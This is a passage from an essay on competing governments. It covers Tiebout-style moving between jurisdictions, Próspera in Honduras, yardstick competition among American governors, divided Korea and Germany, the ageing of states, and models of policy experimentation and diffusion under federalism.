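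Buyers may also be paying for their neighbours rather than for the government. California's supreme court ordered the state to equalize school spending in 1976, and two years later voters cut property taxes in half, so districts lost most of their control over their budgets. According to Fischel, spending then became more equal than in almost any other state, but test scores stayed as unequal as before, and families seemed to care as much as ever about which district they lived in.

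Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh studied moves directly in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (2008). They compared neighbourhoods in urban California in 1990 and 2000, using factories' reports of toxic emissions. Relative to similar places, population grew where the air became cleaner and fell where it became dirtier. This is good evidence that people move towards places that improve, but weaker evidence that they choose governments, since the places were small neighbourhoods and a factory may close for reasons unrelated to local government.

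Studies of taxes come closer to measuring how people choose a government, because legislatures set tax rates. They find that most people hardly move in response to taxes, while some small groups respond strongly. Cristobal Young and colleagues used 13 years of tax returns to follow every American who reported an annual income of a million dollars or more, and found in 2016 that 2.4% of them changed states in a year, compared with 2.9% of the general population. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu reported in 2024 that when California raised its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points in 2012, an additional 0.8% of the taxpayers in the new top bracket left the next year. Most went to states with no income tax.

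Foreigners and specialists are more mobile. Henrik Kleven and colleagues found in 2014 that a Danish tax break for highly paid foreigners had roughly doubled their number in the country. A government that watches who comes and goes will therefore learn mostly what scientists, executives and footballers think of its tax rates. Money is even more mobile, but the pressure this creates to cut taxes is a separate issue.

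### What an official gains by attracting residents

The economist Bryan Caplan has a more basic objection to treating towns as competing firms. A shop owner who cuts costs keeps the savings, but a mayor who finds a way to run the same services on lower taxes does not. In *Tiebout Was Wrong… but Why?*, Caplan compares local government to a quiz that doesn't count towards the final grade, since students won't study hard for it however many classmates they compete with.

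He adds that the model's predictions are visibly false. If towns competed as firms do, many would charge childless people very low taxes, because no one there would be paying for schools. But childless residents subsidize families nearly everywhere. A town also doesn't lose all its residents when its services become slightly worse than the next town's, because moving is costly and people have other reasons to stay.

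The best reply is that homeowners, who can vote, profit when a town is better run because their houses become more valuable. Suppose that waste costs each household $1,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a buyer who expects the waste to continue will pay about $20,000 less for a house there. The owner loses that sum whether she stays or sells, so she has a strong reason to oppose the waste even if she plans to leave. Fischel argues that people protecting their property think through the long-term effects of local policy, and notes that economists have since added a profit motive to the model.

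This reply answers the claim that nobody has anything to gain, but it changes the mechanism from moving to voting. The owner cannot escape her loss by moving, so her remedy is to vote, and exit matters mainly because it sets the price of her house. Caplan objects that if re-election motivates officials, all the usual failures of politics return, because one vote almost never decides even a local election and voters have little reason to inform themselves. His objection is more convincing in a large city than in a small suburb, where a few owners with $20,000 each at stake can make a lot of trouble at a council meeting. Fischel reports work by William Hoyt suggesting that house prices reflect taxes and services less fully where a metropolitan area has one or two large governments, which may be why the model does best in suburbs.

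Homeowners also gain from scarcity. A town can raise the value of its houses by running better schools or by forbidding new houses. Caplan cites research finding that regulation has pushed American house prices to about twice the cost of building, land included. So even if profits motivate these towns, the towns will not always try to attract residents.

### People who cannot leave

People can leave a place only if another will admit them, and both towns and countries restrict entry. Fischel suspects that suburbs that resist new apartment buildings often do so because poorer people might live in them. He describes a model in which the neighbouring city benefits, because the people a rich suburb turns away are better off than the city's average resident. Hirschman's point that exit depends on income therefore applies to entry as well, since poor households find it harder both to pay for a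 move and to find a town that will let them in.

Americans are also moving less. In the 1950s about a fifth of them changed address each year, according to the Census Bureau, and in the early 2020s fewer than a tenth did. Most of those moves were local.

Borders between countries are far harder to cross. The United Nations estimated that 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, were living outside their home countries in mid-2024. In Gallup's surveys for 2023, 16% of adults worldwide said they would move permanently to another country if they could. Oates himself doubted that the model's conclusions carried over to whole countries. People moving between countries have fewer options than people moving between suburbs, and language, culture and family hold them back.

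Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, wants to remove these barriers. In *Free to Move* (2020), he argues that choosing where to live gives people more real political freedom than voting does. A single ballot has almost no chance of changing who governs, so a voter has little reason to study the candidates, whereas a family deciding where to live will get what it chooses and so has good reason to research its options. Somin would give lower levels of government more powers, reduce restrictions on building, and allow much freer immigration. Tiebout's article also recommended making moving easier, but more mildly, through policies that help people move and learn about the places they might move to.

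Somin is right about the incentive, though the Washington parents show that people making a decisive choice can still be badly informed. His argument is strongest for people with the worst governments. Someone who leaves a country without free elections gains a great deal even if neither government ever changes. But this is an argument for sorting, and Hirschman's warning that exit can weaken voice still applies to those who stay.

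### Próspera

Another way to widen people's choices is to create new governments for them to move to. In 2011 the Honduran congress amended the constitution to allow largely self-governing regions, following the American economist Paul Romer's proposal for "charter cities" that would attract residents by offering better rules. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is hostile to the project, reports that the Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2012, that two months later congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it, and that a new amendment in January 2013 created a similar scheme. The new territories are called ZEDEs, from the Spanish for employment and economic development zones.

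The best known is Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. A company based in Delaware set it up and stands to profit if people and firms come, so Caplan's objection does not apply. Próspera ZEDE reported more than $150 million of investment and over 3,000 jobs in *Honduran Supreme Court’s ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families* (2024), a statement defending the zone's existence. These figures don't show how much of the investment came because of better rules, how much came because of lower taxes, or how much would have come to Honduras anyway.

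Some of the people most affected by Próspera never chose it. Inside Climate News' *In Honduras, Libertarians and Legal Claims Threaten to Bankrupt a Nation* describes Crawfish Rock, a fishing village of a few hundred people at the site. Its residents first thought the project was another hotel, and later led a campaign against it.

Honduras repealed the law behind the zones in 2022. In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the framework unconstitutional, and the government's lawyers read the ruling as voiding the zones from the beginning. Próspera ZEDE answers that Honduran law and a trade treaty guarantee it 50 years of legal stability. Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, described the zones in September 2026 as still "legally void", but Próspera continued to operate. That month it swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia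 penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reported that the state's lawyers responded with a criminal complaint against two people for treason and usurping public functions.

The company and two affiliates are also seeking up to $10.775 billion from Honduras in international arbitration. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), issued in March, a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre rejected Honduras's request to have its objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction heard first, so the case is going ahead on its merits.

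As with Oklahoma's ice law, a court ruled on Próspera before anyone had established whether the experiment worked. But Oklahoma could drop its law at little cost. The 50-year guarantee that attracts investors to Próspera also makes it expensive for Honduras to reverse its policy, and the damages claimed are about 70 times the investment Próspera says it brought in.

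## Judging and replacing governments by comparison

People who don't move can still compare their government with those nearby, and if they can vote, they may remove their rulers when other places are doing better. Economists call it yardstick competition when voters or rulers judge a government by how similar jurisdictions are doing. Tiebout relied on it when he expected a city manager with unusually high taxes to lose his job.

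### Bad luck or bad government

When taxes go up, a governor can blame rising costs, and voters usually can't check whether that's true. Suppose a state's public services cost $1,000 per household in an ordinary year and $1,200 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Half of all governors charge what the services cost. The other half add $200 and waste it. Voters see only the tax bill.

A bill of $1,000 proves that the governor is honest, and a bill of $1,400 proves that the governor is dishonest. A bill of $1,200 is equally likely to come from an honest governor in a bad year or a dishonest one in an ordinary year. A replacement would also have an even chance of being honest, so voters have no reason to make a change, and a dishonest governor stays in office after every ordinary year.

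The table shows what voters with a bill of $1,200 can work out from a neighbouring state's bill if both states have their bad years at the same time.

| Neighbour's bill | Kind of year | Governor at home |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Ordinary | Dishonest |
| $1,200 | Unknown | Even odds, as before |
| $1,400 | Bad | Honest |

A dishonest governor is now re-elected only if the year is ordinary and the neighbour's governor is dishonest too. His chance falls from a half to a quarter, even though nobody has moved to another state. But if the two states' costs rose and fell independently, the neighbour's bill would not help voters judge their own governor. It also would not help if the two governors were always both honest or both dishonest, perhaps because one party picked them. Their bills would then always match, and the dishonest governor's chance would return to a half.

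This is a simplified version of a model that Besley and Case (1992) built in *Incumbent Behavior* and tested on American governors. In their model, dishonest governors can also restrain themselves to stay in office. Suppose that costs are $1,100 per household, that a governor can take at most $200 per household in a term, and that the $200 he could take next term is worth $160 to him now. If voters tolerate a tax bill of $1,200, he takes $100 and wins re-election. If a neighbouring state's lower taxes make them tolerate only $1,150, he takes $50. If they tolerate only $1,120, restraint is worth just $180 to him ($20 now plus $160 for next term), so he takes the full $200, charges $1,300 and loses. Comparison can therefore raise taxes for a term, although in the model it also removes bad governors more often.

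### American governors and their neighbours' taxes

Besley and Case used data on the 48 mainland states from 1960 to 1989. In 1980, a couple earning $60,000 owed $108 in state income tax in Tennessee and $4,700 in New York. Because tax levels differed so much between states, they compared the change in each state's taxes over two years with the average change in the states bordering it. They used two measures, the income tax owed by a couple earning $40,000, which covered 85 elections, and the sales and income taxes collected per person, which covered 266. They counted a governor as defeated if he lost, or if he could have run again but retired from politics.

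Governors were more likely to lose if they raised taxes and less likely to lose if neighbouring states did. When Besley and Case estimated voting and tax-setting together, the two effects were almost equal, so a tax rise that the neighbours matched did a governor little harm. They describe the effects as large and significant, but none of the four estimates (two from each set of figures) is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A simpler analysis of the 85 elections finds a clear effect of neighbours' taxes. Besley and Case (1995), the published version, calls the results "encouraging", which seems a fair description.

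People moving between states would produce the opposite of what Besley and Case found. If voters who hated a tax rise left, those who remained would be more content, and the governor would be safer. A tax rise next door would send voters who hate tax rises into the state and put its governor in more danger. Besley and Case do mention that voters may instead have their own idea of a reasonable tax rise, which neighbours' taxes merely happen to track. They also had no measure of the quality of services, so a governor who spent the money on better schools counted the same as one who wasted it.

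Governors seemed to watch their neighbours too. In the joint estimates, when bordering states raised taxes by a dollar, a state raised its own by 7 to 15 cents. This is weaker evidence of yardstick competition, because states competing for shoppers or firms would also follow one another's taxes.

### Divided countries

Neighboring governors work under much the same constitution and economic system, so comparing them can reveal little about either system. Divided countries make it possible to compare the systems themselves. Korea split into a communist North and a capitalist South after Japan's occupation ended in 1945. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, treat the division as a "quasi-natural experiment", meaning that similar populations came under different economic institutions, much as if an experimenter had assigned them.

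South Korea's output per person rose from less than 10% of the American level in 1960 to more than 70% today, according to Johnson's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Origins of Shared Prosperity* (2025). The South's central bank estimates that the North's income per person in 2025 was about 3.6% of the South's (The Korea Times, 2026). The exact figure deserves little trust because the bank has to work from sources such as intelligence and foreign trading agencies (*North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024*, The Kathmandu Post, 2025). But the North would still be very poor if the true figure were three times as high.

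The comparison between North and South Korea took a long time to become informative. North Korea grew quickly in the mid to late 1950s, and South Korea's income per person overtook the North's only in the mid to late 1960s, according to estimates in The Asia Business Daily's *Northern Growth Rate Continues to Decline*. Anyone judging the two systems by their results in 1960 would have chosen the wrong one. The comparison also can't show which institution was responsible for the difference. South Korea was under authoritarian rule for most of the period before 1987, so its early growth is better evidence for its economic system than for elections.

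Germany's division is an imperfect second test of the same question. East and West had similar output per person before the war, and by the time the communist state collapsed, the East's was less than half the West's. But *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the two populations already differed before the division. The border followed old state and provincial boundaries. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up 35.6% of the labour force in the future West and nearly 12 percentage points more in the future East. In December 1924, the Communist Party won about 5% of the vote in the future West and twice that in the future East.

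The occupying powers then treated the two halves differently. East Germans paid 1,065 Reichsmarks per person in reparations, compared with 23 for West Germans. Soviet forces also dismantled factories, and in 1948 the East had 69% of its 1936 industrial capital, while the West had more than in 1936. About a fifth of the East's population left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were better educated than the West Germans they joined. Their departure was a sign that the East was failing, but it also spoiled the comparison by moving skilled people west.

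Becker and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure precisely how much communism harmed East Germany. They are most concerned about studies of attitudes, such as whether communism made people less enterprising, because some of the differences between East and West already existed in 1925. It is safer to conclude that communism made East Germany poorer. Lost factories and emigration probably explain part of the economic gap with West Germany, but North Korea also fell behind South Korea, even though it was ahead at first.

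None of this removed a government by itself. The gap between the Koreas has been plain for decades, and the North's rulers are still in power. People who see that their government is failing also need a way to replace it.

### Popper's test

The philosopher Karl Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, asks how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He thought that political theorists since Plato had asked the wrong question, who should rule, and had answered it with the wise, the people or the workers. He had already reduced the forms of state to two in Der Spiegel (1987), those where people can remove bad rulers without violence and those where they can't.

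Popper valued elections more for dismissing governments than for choosing them, because he did not think majorities are always or even usually right. Athenians knew that a popular vote could go badly wrong, and he thought it hard, if not impossible, to write a constitution that prevents mistakes. He wanted election day to be "a Day of Judgment" for a party that had governed alone and could not blame anyone else, so he opposed proportional representation, which tends to produce coalitions. A party that loses a tenth of its votes can then stay in power by finding a new partner, and voters get used to the idea that they can't hold anyone responsible. Popper was probably too hard on coalitions, which voters do sometimes remove, but he was right that voters need to know whom to blame.

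His test does not depend on other countries. A world government would pass if it left office whenever it lost a vote, and having a hundred free neighbours would not help a dictatorship pass. If being able to remove bad rulers were all that mattered, one government would be enough. But a government that starts out easy to correct may not stay that way.

### Whether states decay with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for signs of ageing in hundreds of premodern states. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. If states didn't age, the risk would stay the same however long they had lasted. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington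 State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

Historians have trouble deciding when a state has ended. Luke Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, compiled the main data and describes it in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). An ending can be the collapse of a whole society, a coup, a new dynasty or a change like Rome's from republic to empire. Kemp partly addresses this problem in Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), reporting that the pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties. It also appeared in both of their databases, which covered 324 and 291 states. An earlier analysis of 42 empires had found no effect of age.

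It is less clear that the pattern shows decay. According to the article's own summary, quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), new states "have some benefit of youth" that wears off. Some of that benefit may be an illusion, because a state that lasted five years is less likely to have left records. Scheffer and colleagues suggest growing inequality, complexity and environmental damage as possible causes, but their analysis of lifespans doesn't test these. A long-lived state also isn't necessarily well governed. Kemp points out that many of these states were predatory and that some communities did better after they fell.

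### Hanson's worry about world government

In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson observes that systems made of many competing parts often keep improving, while the parts themselves decline. Life on Earth accumulates innovations although every organism dies, and industries with many firms keep innovating although individual firms slow down. Large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually scrap them, and empires fall. Hanson worries that global governance may decline in the same way. He later added the study by Scheffer and colleagues as further evidence.

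Hanson's analogy with firms is weaker than it looks. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 in *The mortality of companies*. About half disappeared within roughly a decade of listing, but an old company was about as likely to disappear in a given year as a young one. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8%. Hanson accepts that a firm's age doesn't affect its risk of death, and relies on evidence that older firms grow more slowly, but a firm can grow slowly because it has already won most of the customers it could win.

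The example of firms does support a different argument for having rival governments. An industry can improve even if no firm ever decays, as long as better firms replace worse ones. Similarly, a world government might not decay over 300 years but still keep a bad rule all that time, because there was no better-run country whose results could reveal the problem.

Software is a closer match for law, since each amendment has to fit with existing law. But a company can rewrite its own program without a rival forcing it to. Hanson himself mentions that the emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and reorganized, which was also a repair from within. Such repairs depend on whether anyone in charge is willing to start again.

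The empires in Scheffer's data had many rivals, so they are poor evidence about a government without any. Some fell to conquest, a threat that a world government would not face from outside. Hanson's most encouraging analogy is the Earth's biosphere, a single system that renews itself because the species inside it compete. By that reasoning, a world government might avoid decay if it left its provinces enough independence. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough, and leaves the question open.

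### What elections can correct

Elections are good at correcting failures that voters can feel and blame on someone in office, such as a corrupt minister or a tax rise that brought no improvement in services. Voters can compare this year with last year, and an opposition party has an incentive to point out what went wrong. A world government with real elections could correct many such mistakes. It could also compare its provinces, as American voters compare states.

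A mistake that every party accepted and every province shared would be harder to detect. North Korea's output per person grew by about 1% a year from 1961 to 1988, or about 30% in total, according to estimates in The Asia Business Daily. If South Korea did not exist, a government could present that as steady progress. Comparing northern provinces with each other would not have exposed the problem, because they all had the same economic system. A single AI controller that judged all its regions by the same mistaken standard could also miss its errors.

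People without an outside example could still learn from history or reason that something better was possible. But arguments about untried institutions are hard to settle, and voters have good reason to be wary of such institutions. Copying an institution that already works under a neighboring government is less risky, but reformers under Bostrom's bad singleton would have no such example.

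## Whether separate governments experiment enough

A neighbour's example helps reformers only if some government has gone first. Brandeis did not explain why a state would want to serve as a laboratory for the others. Universities pay scientists to run experiments, and scientists gain prestige when others use their results. But Oklahomans bear the consequences if their state tries a bad law, and they gain nothing when Kansas copies a good one.

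### Fifty states and one trial

Suppose that trying a new policy costs a state 20 and has a 0.1 chance of success. A successful policy is worth 100 to each of 50 states, and any state can copy it at no cost. Each state's expected benefit from running the trial is only 10, so none runs it, even though the expected benefit to all 50 states is 500, or 25 times the cost. Economists call it free-riding when people leave others to pay for something they would all enjoy.

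Cheaper trials reduce the problem without removing it. If a trial costs 5, a state will run one when nobody else does. But if other states are also running trials, its success matters only when all of theirs fail. With six others trying, a state expects to gain about 5.3 from joining in, slightly more than the cost. With seven others trying, it expects to gain only 4.8, so it prefers to wait. Seven states therefore experiment and 43 wait, although the union would do best with 44 trials. The chance that at least one state finds a good policy is 52% with seven trials and 99% with 44.

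Adding more states doesn't increase the number that experiment. With 500 states, seven would still experiment, because each state's decision depends only on how many others do. Cai and Treisman prove more generally that when each government experiments with some probability, the expected number of experiments approaches a fixed limit as the number of districts grows, and any one district's chance of experimenting falls towards zero.

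Differences between states encourage them to experiment. If a copied policy were worth only 50 because it suited the state that invented it better than any other, all 50 states would pay 5 to run their own trials, because even a state certain of finding something to copy would expect to gain 5 from the chance of finding a policy that suited it properly.

### Governors who want to keep their jobs

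Politicians make these decisions for states, and they may lose an election if a trial fails. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, began the formal study of this problem with a model in which politicians' rewards depend on how well their policies perform compared with their neighbours'. She found that free-riding weakens their reasons to experiment, and that uncoordinated governments may also waste effort by repeating one another's trials.

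Yardstick competition, in which voters judge a governor against neighbouring ones, can also discourage governors from sharing discoveries. Cai and Treisman give the example of a local government that finds a cheaper way to track bureaucratic waste. Its leader looks best to voters while the method stays secret. So although yardstick competition helps voters spot a bad governor, it may slow the spread of good ideas.

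The risk of losing office affects how willing governments are to experiment, even if they can't copy each other. Suppose that a governor has a 60% chance of re-election under the existing policy, and that a new policy would secure re-election if it worked and end the governor's career if it failed. The governor will refuse to try it unless its chance of success is above 60%, however much the state would gain. Cai and Treisman derive this rule in a version of their model where voters judge results rather than promises. It implies that governors become more willing to gamble on a new policy as their chance of re-election under the existing one falls.

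In *Political Accountability and Policy Experimentation*, Willems (2013) also finds that politicians who want re-election favour the status quo when voters are unsure how competent they are. This is not always bad, since voters may dislike risk even more than politicians do. If a country experiments too little as a result, he suggests direct democracy or electing politicians who enjoy taking risks.

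These pressures apply to presidents as well as governors. To judge federalism, we need to know whether a central government would do any better.

### Would a central government experiment more?

*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf 2002) compares regional and central government in a model with two regions and two periods. In each period, a government chooses between a policy whose value it knows and a new one whose value it can learn only by trying it. Results in one region give some information about the other. A regional government counts only its own region's benefit from a trial, while the central government counts both regions' benefits but has to impose the same policy on both.

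The central government experiments more if the new policy's results in the two regions are similar enough. Similarity tempts each region to wait for the other's results, and it also reduces the loss from a uniform policy. Adding more regions makes it more likely that the central government experiments more. Strumpf also found that making a new policy more promising for one region can reduce the total number of trials, because that region then certainly experiments and its neighbour, which might otherwise have experimented too, does not.

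Separate governments may do better when there are several new policies to choose from. In Strumpf's model, a region learns more by testing a policy its neighbour isn't testing, so regions that want to free-ride on each other try different policies. Cai and Treisman find instead that regions may all test the same policy and leave the alternatives untested. The two results are compatible because Strumpf's new policies look equally good in advance, whereas in Cai and Treisman's case one looks clearly better than the rest. Separate governments are therefore most likely to neglect policies that look less promising in advance.

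Strumpf assumes that a central government must set the same policy everywhere, partly on the ground that regions given the worst trials would resist. Cai and Treisman drop this assumption because central governments often test policies in selected places. They ask instead what candidates would promise in order to win. Their model has three districts with equal numbers of voters. A candidate for local office must please one district, and a candidate for national office must please any two of the three.

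Suppose a country has three districts, and a district that tries a new policy gains 10 a year if the policy works and loses 20 if it fails. The policy has a 30% chance of working, so a district that tries it expects to lose 11 in the first year. If it works, all three districts can use it in the second year, which gives each an expected gain of 3. Over the two years the country as a whole expects to lose 2, so nobody should run the trial, and no district would choose to. But a national candidate who promises to run it in one district offers the other two an expected gain of 3 each, and wins two districts to one against a rival who promises no trial.

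The rival can respond by promising trials in two districts, or a trial in a different district, so any promise can be beaten. In the model, the candidates promise zero, one or two trials with equal probability, which gives one harmful trial on average. Competition for votes can also produce too few trials. If trials in all three districts would be best, candidates may leave one district out because its voters would rather learn from the others.

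The central government in this model almost always runs at least as many trials as separate governments would, and usually too many, while separate governments run too few. Cai and Treisman conclude that decentralization can be valuable because it prevents reckless experiments, and they note that American colonists attacked the Stamp Act as a "dangerous innovation". This nearly reverses Brandeis's argument, although he too wanted to protect the rest of the country from risk. The result depends on candidates needing only a bare majority, so it offers little evidence about a single AI controller that needs no votes.

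Cai and Treisman report that the United States was 23rd of the 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability and survivors' benefits. Counting the first state laws would raise it only to about 18th. It was last on sickness and maternity benefits. They also note that Canada's national government tried to introduce health insurance during the Depression, but a constitutional tribunal ruled that the subject belonged to the provinces. Another attempt failed in 1945 because the provinces would not agree. Saskatchewan is famous for trying public hospital insurance in the late 1940s, a decade before the country adopted it, but it went first partly because provinces had the power to block a national program.

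This is good evidence against the claim that state laboratories put the United States ahead in social policy, but weaker evidence about experimentation in general. A country can be late to adopt pensions because its voters don't want them, and pensions were no longer a new idea by the time most countries adopted them.

### Experiments that neighbours cannot use

The models discussed so far deal with how many trials governments run. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) also examines which policies they choose to test. In its model, two districts want somewhat different policies. For example, one might prefer a health reform that relies more on markets, and the other a reform that redistributes more. Each district picks a version of the policy and decides whether to pay for a trial. After seeing both results, it keeps its own version or copies its neighbour's.

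Suppose that a trial costs 25 and has a one in three chance of success, that success is worth 100, and that two districts' favourite versions lie 4 units apart on a scale. A district loses the square of the distance between its favourite and the version it adopts, so copying its neighbour's favourite loses it 16. If both districts test their favourites, and each can copy the other if its own trial fails, each expects to gain 27. But a district that only waits to copy its neighbour expects to gain 28, so each has an incentive to stop testing.

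A district can keep its neighbour experimenting by choosing a version that the neighbour would dislike copying. In this example, each district tests a version about 1.1 units beyond its own favourite, in the direction away from the other, and expects to gain only 23.7. The best arrangement would be for each to move 0.9 units from its favourite towards the other, which would make a success easier to share and raise each district's expected gain to 27.8. Both would gain even by agreeing to test their favourites, but neither could trust the other to run its trial.

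Callander and Harstad propose a contest in which a central government waits for the results and then imposes one version on both districts. It picks the successful one or, if both succeed or both fail, the one closer to the median voter's preferences. A district that doesn't experiment risks getting its neighbour's version, perhaps even a failed one. This gives it a stronger reason to run a trial, so its neighbour has less need to move its own policy away. The table shows what each district can expect.

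| Arrangement | Favourites 3 units apart | Favourites 4 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a promise to test their favourites | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Each district decides for itself | 17.9 | 23.7 |
| Contest to set a common policy | 20.6 | 22.2 |

When the districts decide for themselves, the pair 3 units apart does worse than the pair 4 units apart, because each district has to move further from its favourite policy to stop the other free-riding. The best distance is 5 units, at which both can safely test their favourites and expect 25. Two identical districts would average 20.8, since only one of them would experiment. The contest helps the pair 3 units apart, but for the pair 4 units apart, the harm from forcing one policy on both outweighs the benefit of better incentives.

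Callander's main example, as Andrews (2015) reports, is the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform that took elements from a law Massachusetts had passed under Governor Mitt Romney. The example shows a state policy becoming national policy, but not that Massachusetts acted because it hoped to win a contest to set national policy or feared losing one. The states also had not committed to adopting whatever worked best.

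The contest also works badly in a large union. Callander and Harstad show that it can do better than separate choice only when the number of districts is less than one divided by the chance of success. With a 0.1 chance, that means fewer than ten districts, so the contest would not help the 50 states in the earlier example. With that many states, another state would probably succeed, and a state with a good policy of its own might have to give it up.

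Payment is a better remedy. If each state that copied a successful policy paid the state that first tried it a little over 2, the first state would expect enough from the other 49 to cover the trial's cost of 20. Each copying state would still keep almost 98 of the 100 it gained. In the two-district model, the right payment makes separate choice as good as the best possible plan, which the contest never does. A federal grant of just over 10 towards the trial would also persuade a state to run it. Either way, governments can fix the basic free-riding problem and keep control of their policies, provided someone can tell which policies have worked and who tried them first.

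### Ambitious politicians

Some politicians experiment to win higher office. Kotsogiannis and Schwager (2004), in *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems*, model two governors who will later compete to be president. New policies turn out better under an able governor, so a governor can show ability by trying one. In the outcome they study, only able governors dare to experiment. If half of all governors are able, the two states run one trial between them on average, even when the policy is so unpromising that the president of a unitary country would run none.

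Kotsogiannis and Schwager take this to support Brandeis, but it supports him only on the number of trials. In their model, the president of a unitary country declines the extra trials after weighing the gains and losses in both states, so the country would be better off without them. When both governors experiment, the second trial also adds no information, because the model assumes that a new policy turns out equally good or bad in both states.

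Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, study politicians who gain more from a brilliant reputation than they lose from a poor one. If the public cannot easily see how these politicians make policy, local ones try more varied policies than national ones. But people learn more under decentralization only if the districts are similar enough.

In Strumpf's model, by contrast, similar regions experiment less than a central government would. The results probably differ because the governments in the models have different motives. Strumpf's governments want good policies and will let a similar neighbour find them. Politicians who want to impress people have to try something themselves, and their results are more useful elsewhere when the regions are similar. So whether similar states experiment enough may depend on how ambitious their governors are.

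### Simulated searches

In 2000, Ken Kollman, John Miller and Scott Page published a computer simulation of what many governments could find if they all kept searching. In it, a central government is better at solving hard problems, while local governments can try many approaches at once. Local search did best on moderately difficult problems. The central government did better on very easy ones, where variety adds little, and on very hard ones, where its greater skill matters more.

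Suppose instead that all governments are equally skilled, start with policies of quality 1, and improve them over 100 rounds. In each round, a government changes each of its policies at random, making it 1% better on average but sometimes worse. Local governments then close half the gap between their own version and the best one anywhere. The central government has no neighbours to copy, so it can only go halfway back to its old version when a change turns out badly. Over 50,000 simulated runs, the central government reached an average quality of 3.7, four local governments reached 7.8, and 20 reached 11.9.

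The local governments also corrected their mistakes more reliably. Results typically varied between runs by about 6% of the average under the central government and 1% with 20 local ones. The central government could not keep up even with a 40% cost advantage from the start. But if its changes improved policies by 2% on average instead of 1%, it reached 8.2, ahead of four local governments but behind eight. At 2.5%, it reached 12.8, ahead of the 20 local governments.

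The central government does worse in the original comparison because it can try only one version of each policy at a time. Cai and Treisman's objection to Strumpf's uniform centre therefore applies to this simulation, as they say it does to Kollman, Miller and Page's. The local governments also experiment in every round, even when it leaves them worse off, so none of them free-rides. The simulation is good evidence that parallel trials with copying find better policies than a single line of trials, but it is no evidence that separate governments would run those trials or that only they could.

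### Who designs the experiments

American states try many new policies, on subjects from climate change to voter identification, despite small budgets, short legislative sessions and reasons to wait. One explanation is that people outside state government do much of the work of drafting and promoting these policies. After the 2016 elections gave Republicans full control of Iowa's government for the first time in nearly two decades, they soon changed the state's law on public-sector unions. Their bill drew heavily on a proposal from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws. An affiliate of a national network of right-leaning think tanks published papers supporting the bill. Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, pressed legislators to promise their votes.

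National groups like these have less reason to free-ride, because a group that wants a policy in all 50 states counts the benefit in all of them. In the earlier example, it would pay 20 for the trial even if it valued success at only 5 per state, because a 0.1 chance of 250 is worth 25. It can also reuse the same research and draft law, and protect a nervous legislator with money and volunteers.

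But such a group may promote a policy in ways that make it harder to learn from the trial. It will choose a state where its allies hold power, even if a trial elsewhere would be more informative. Because it usually wants the policy already, it has little reason to measure the effects carefully or to campaign for repeal if they are bad. Several states may pass the same law more because the group has influence there than because the law has worked.

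This weakens the common argument for federalism that states will invent more if Washington leaves them alone. The groups behind many state laws aren't trying to give one state an edge over the others, and many trials take place inside federal programmes, with federal money. Separate governments can still be useful for experiments, because a party that loses a national election can try its policies in the states it governs. In a unitary country, it would have to ask its opponents to run the trial. The main threat to such trials is a national majority that stops them through conditions on federal funding or laws that override state law.

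## Whether governments copy the policies that work

States often copy each other's policies, but their reasons may have little to do with the policies' results. Policy learning means adopting or dropping a policy because of evidence about how it has worked elsewhere. The argument for states as laboratories depends on how much of the copying is policy learning.

### Why adoption dates are not enough

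*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) maps the spread of state programs that monitor prescriptions of addictive drugs. States that adopted them tended to be near one another. A state might start such a program after its neighbour for at least four reasons.

| Reason | Why the state follows its neighbour | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Fewer people are dying of overdoses next door | States copy programs that worked and ignore those that failed |
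| Competition | People who can no longer get pills next door cross the border for them | States act when border traffic grows, whatever happens to deaths |
| Imitation | Respectable states now have such a program | States copy those they admire, whatever the results |
| Coercion | The federal government withholds money from states without one | States act when the money is at stake |

Imitation may also help explain why countries with very different needs have similar ministries. Coercion includes direct orders from a central government. In China, such orders can turn a local trial into national policy.

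Neighbouring states may also adopt the same policy without influencing each other. If addiction rises in Kentucky and Tennessee at the same time, each may act independently. Either influence or a shared problem can produce clusters of nearby states that adopt at about the same time, so adoption dates alone rarely show which explanation is right. It also helps to know whether the policy was working in the places that had it first.

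Even when lawmakers learn from other states, they may be learning that a policy helped the politicians who passed it, rather than that it achieved its goals. Karch (2024) draws this distinction in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States*. For example, a governor might copy a neighboring state's tax cut because it won votes there. Those votes are evidence that the tax cut worked only if voters could tell whether it had.

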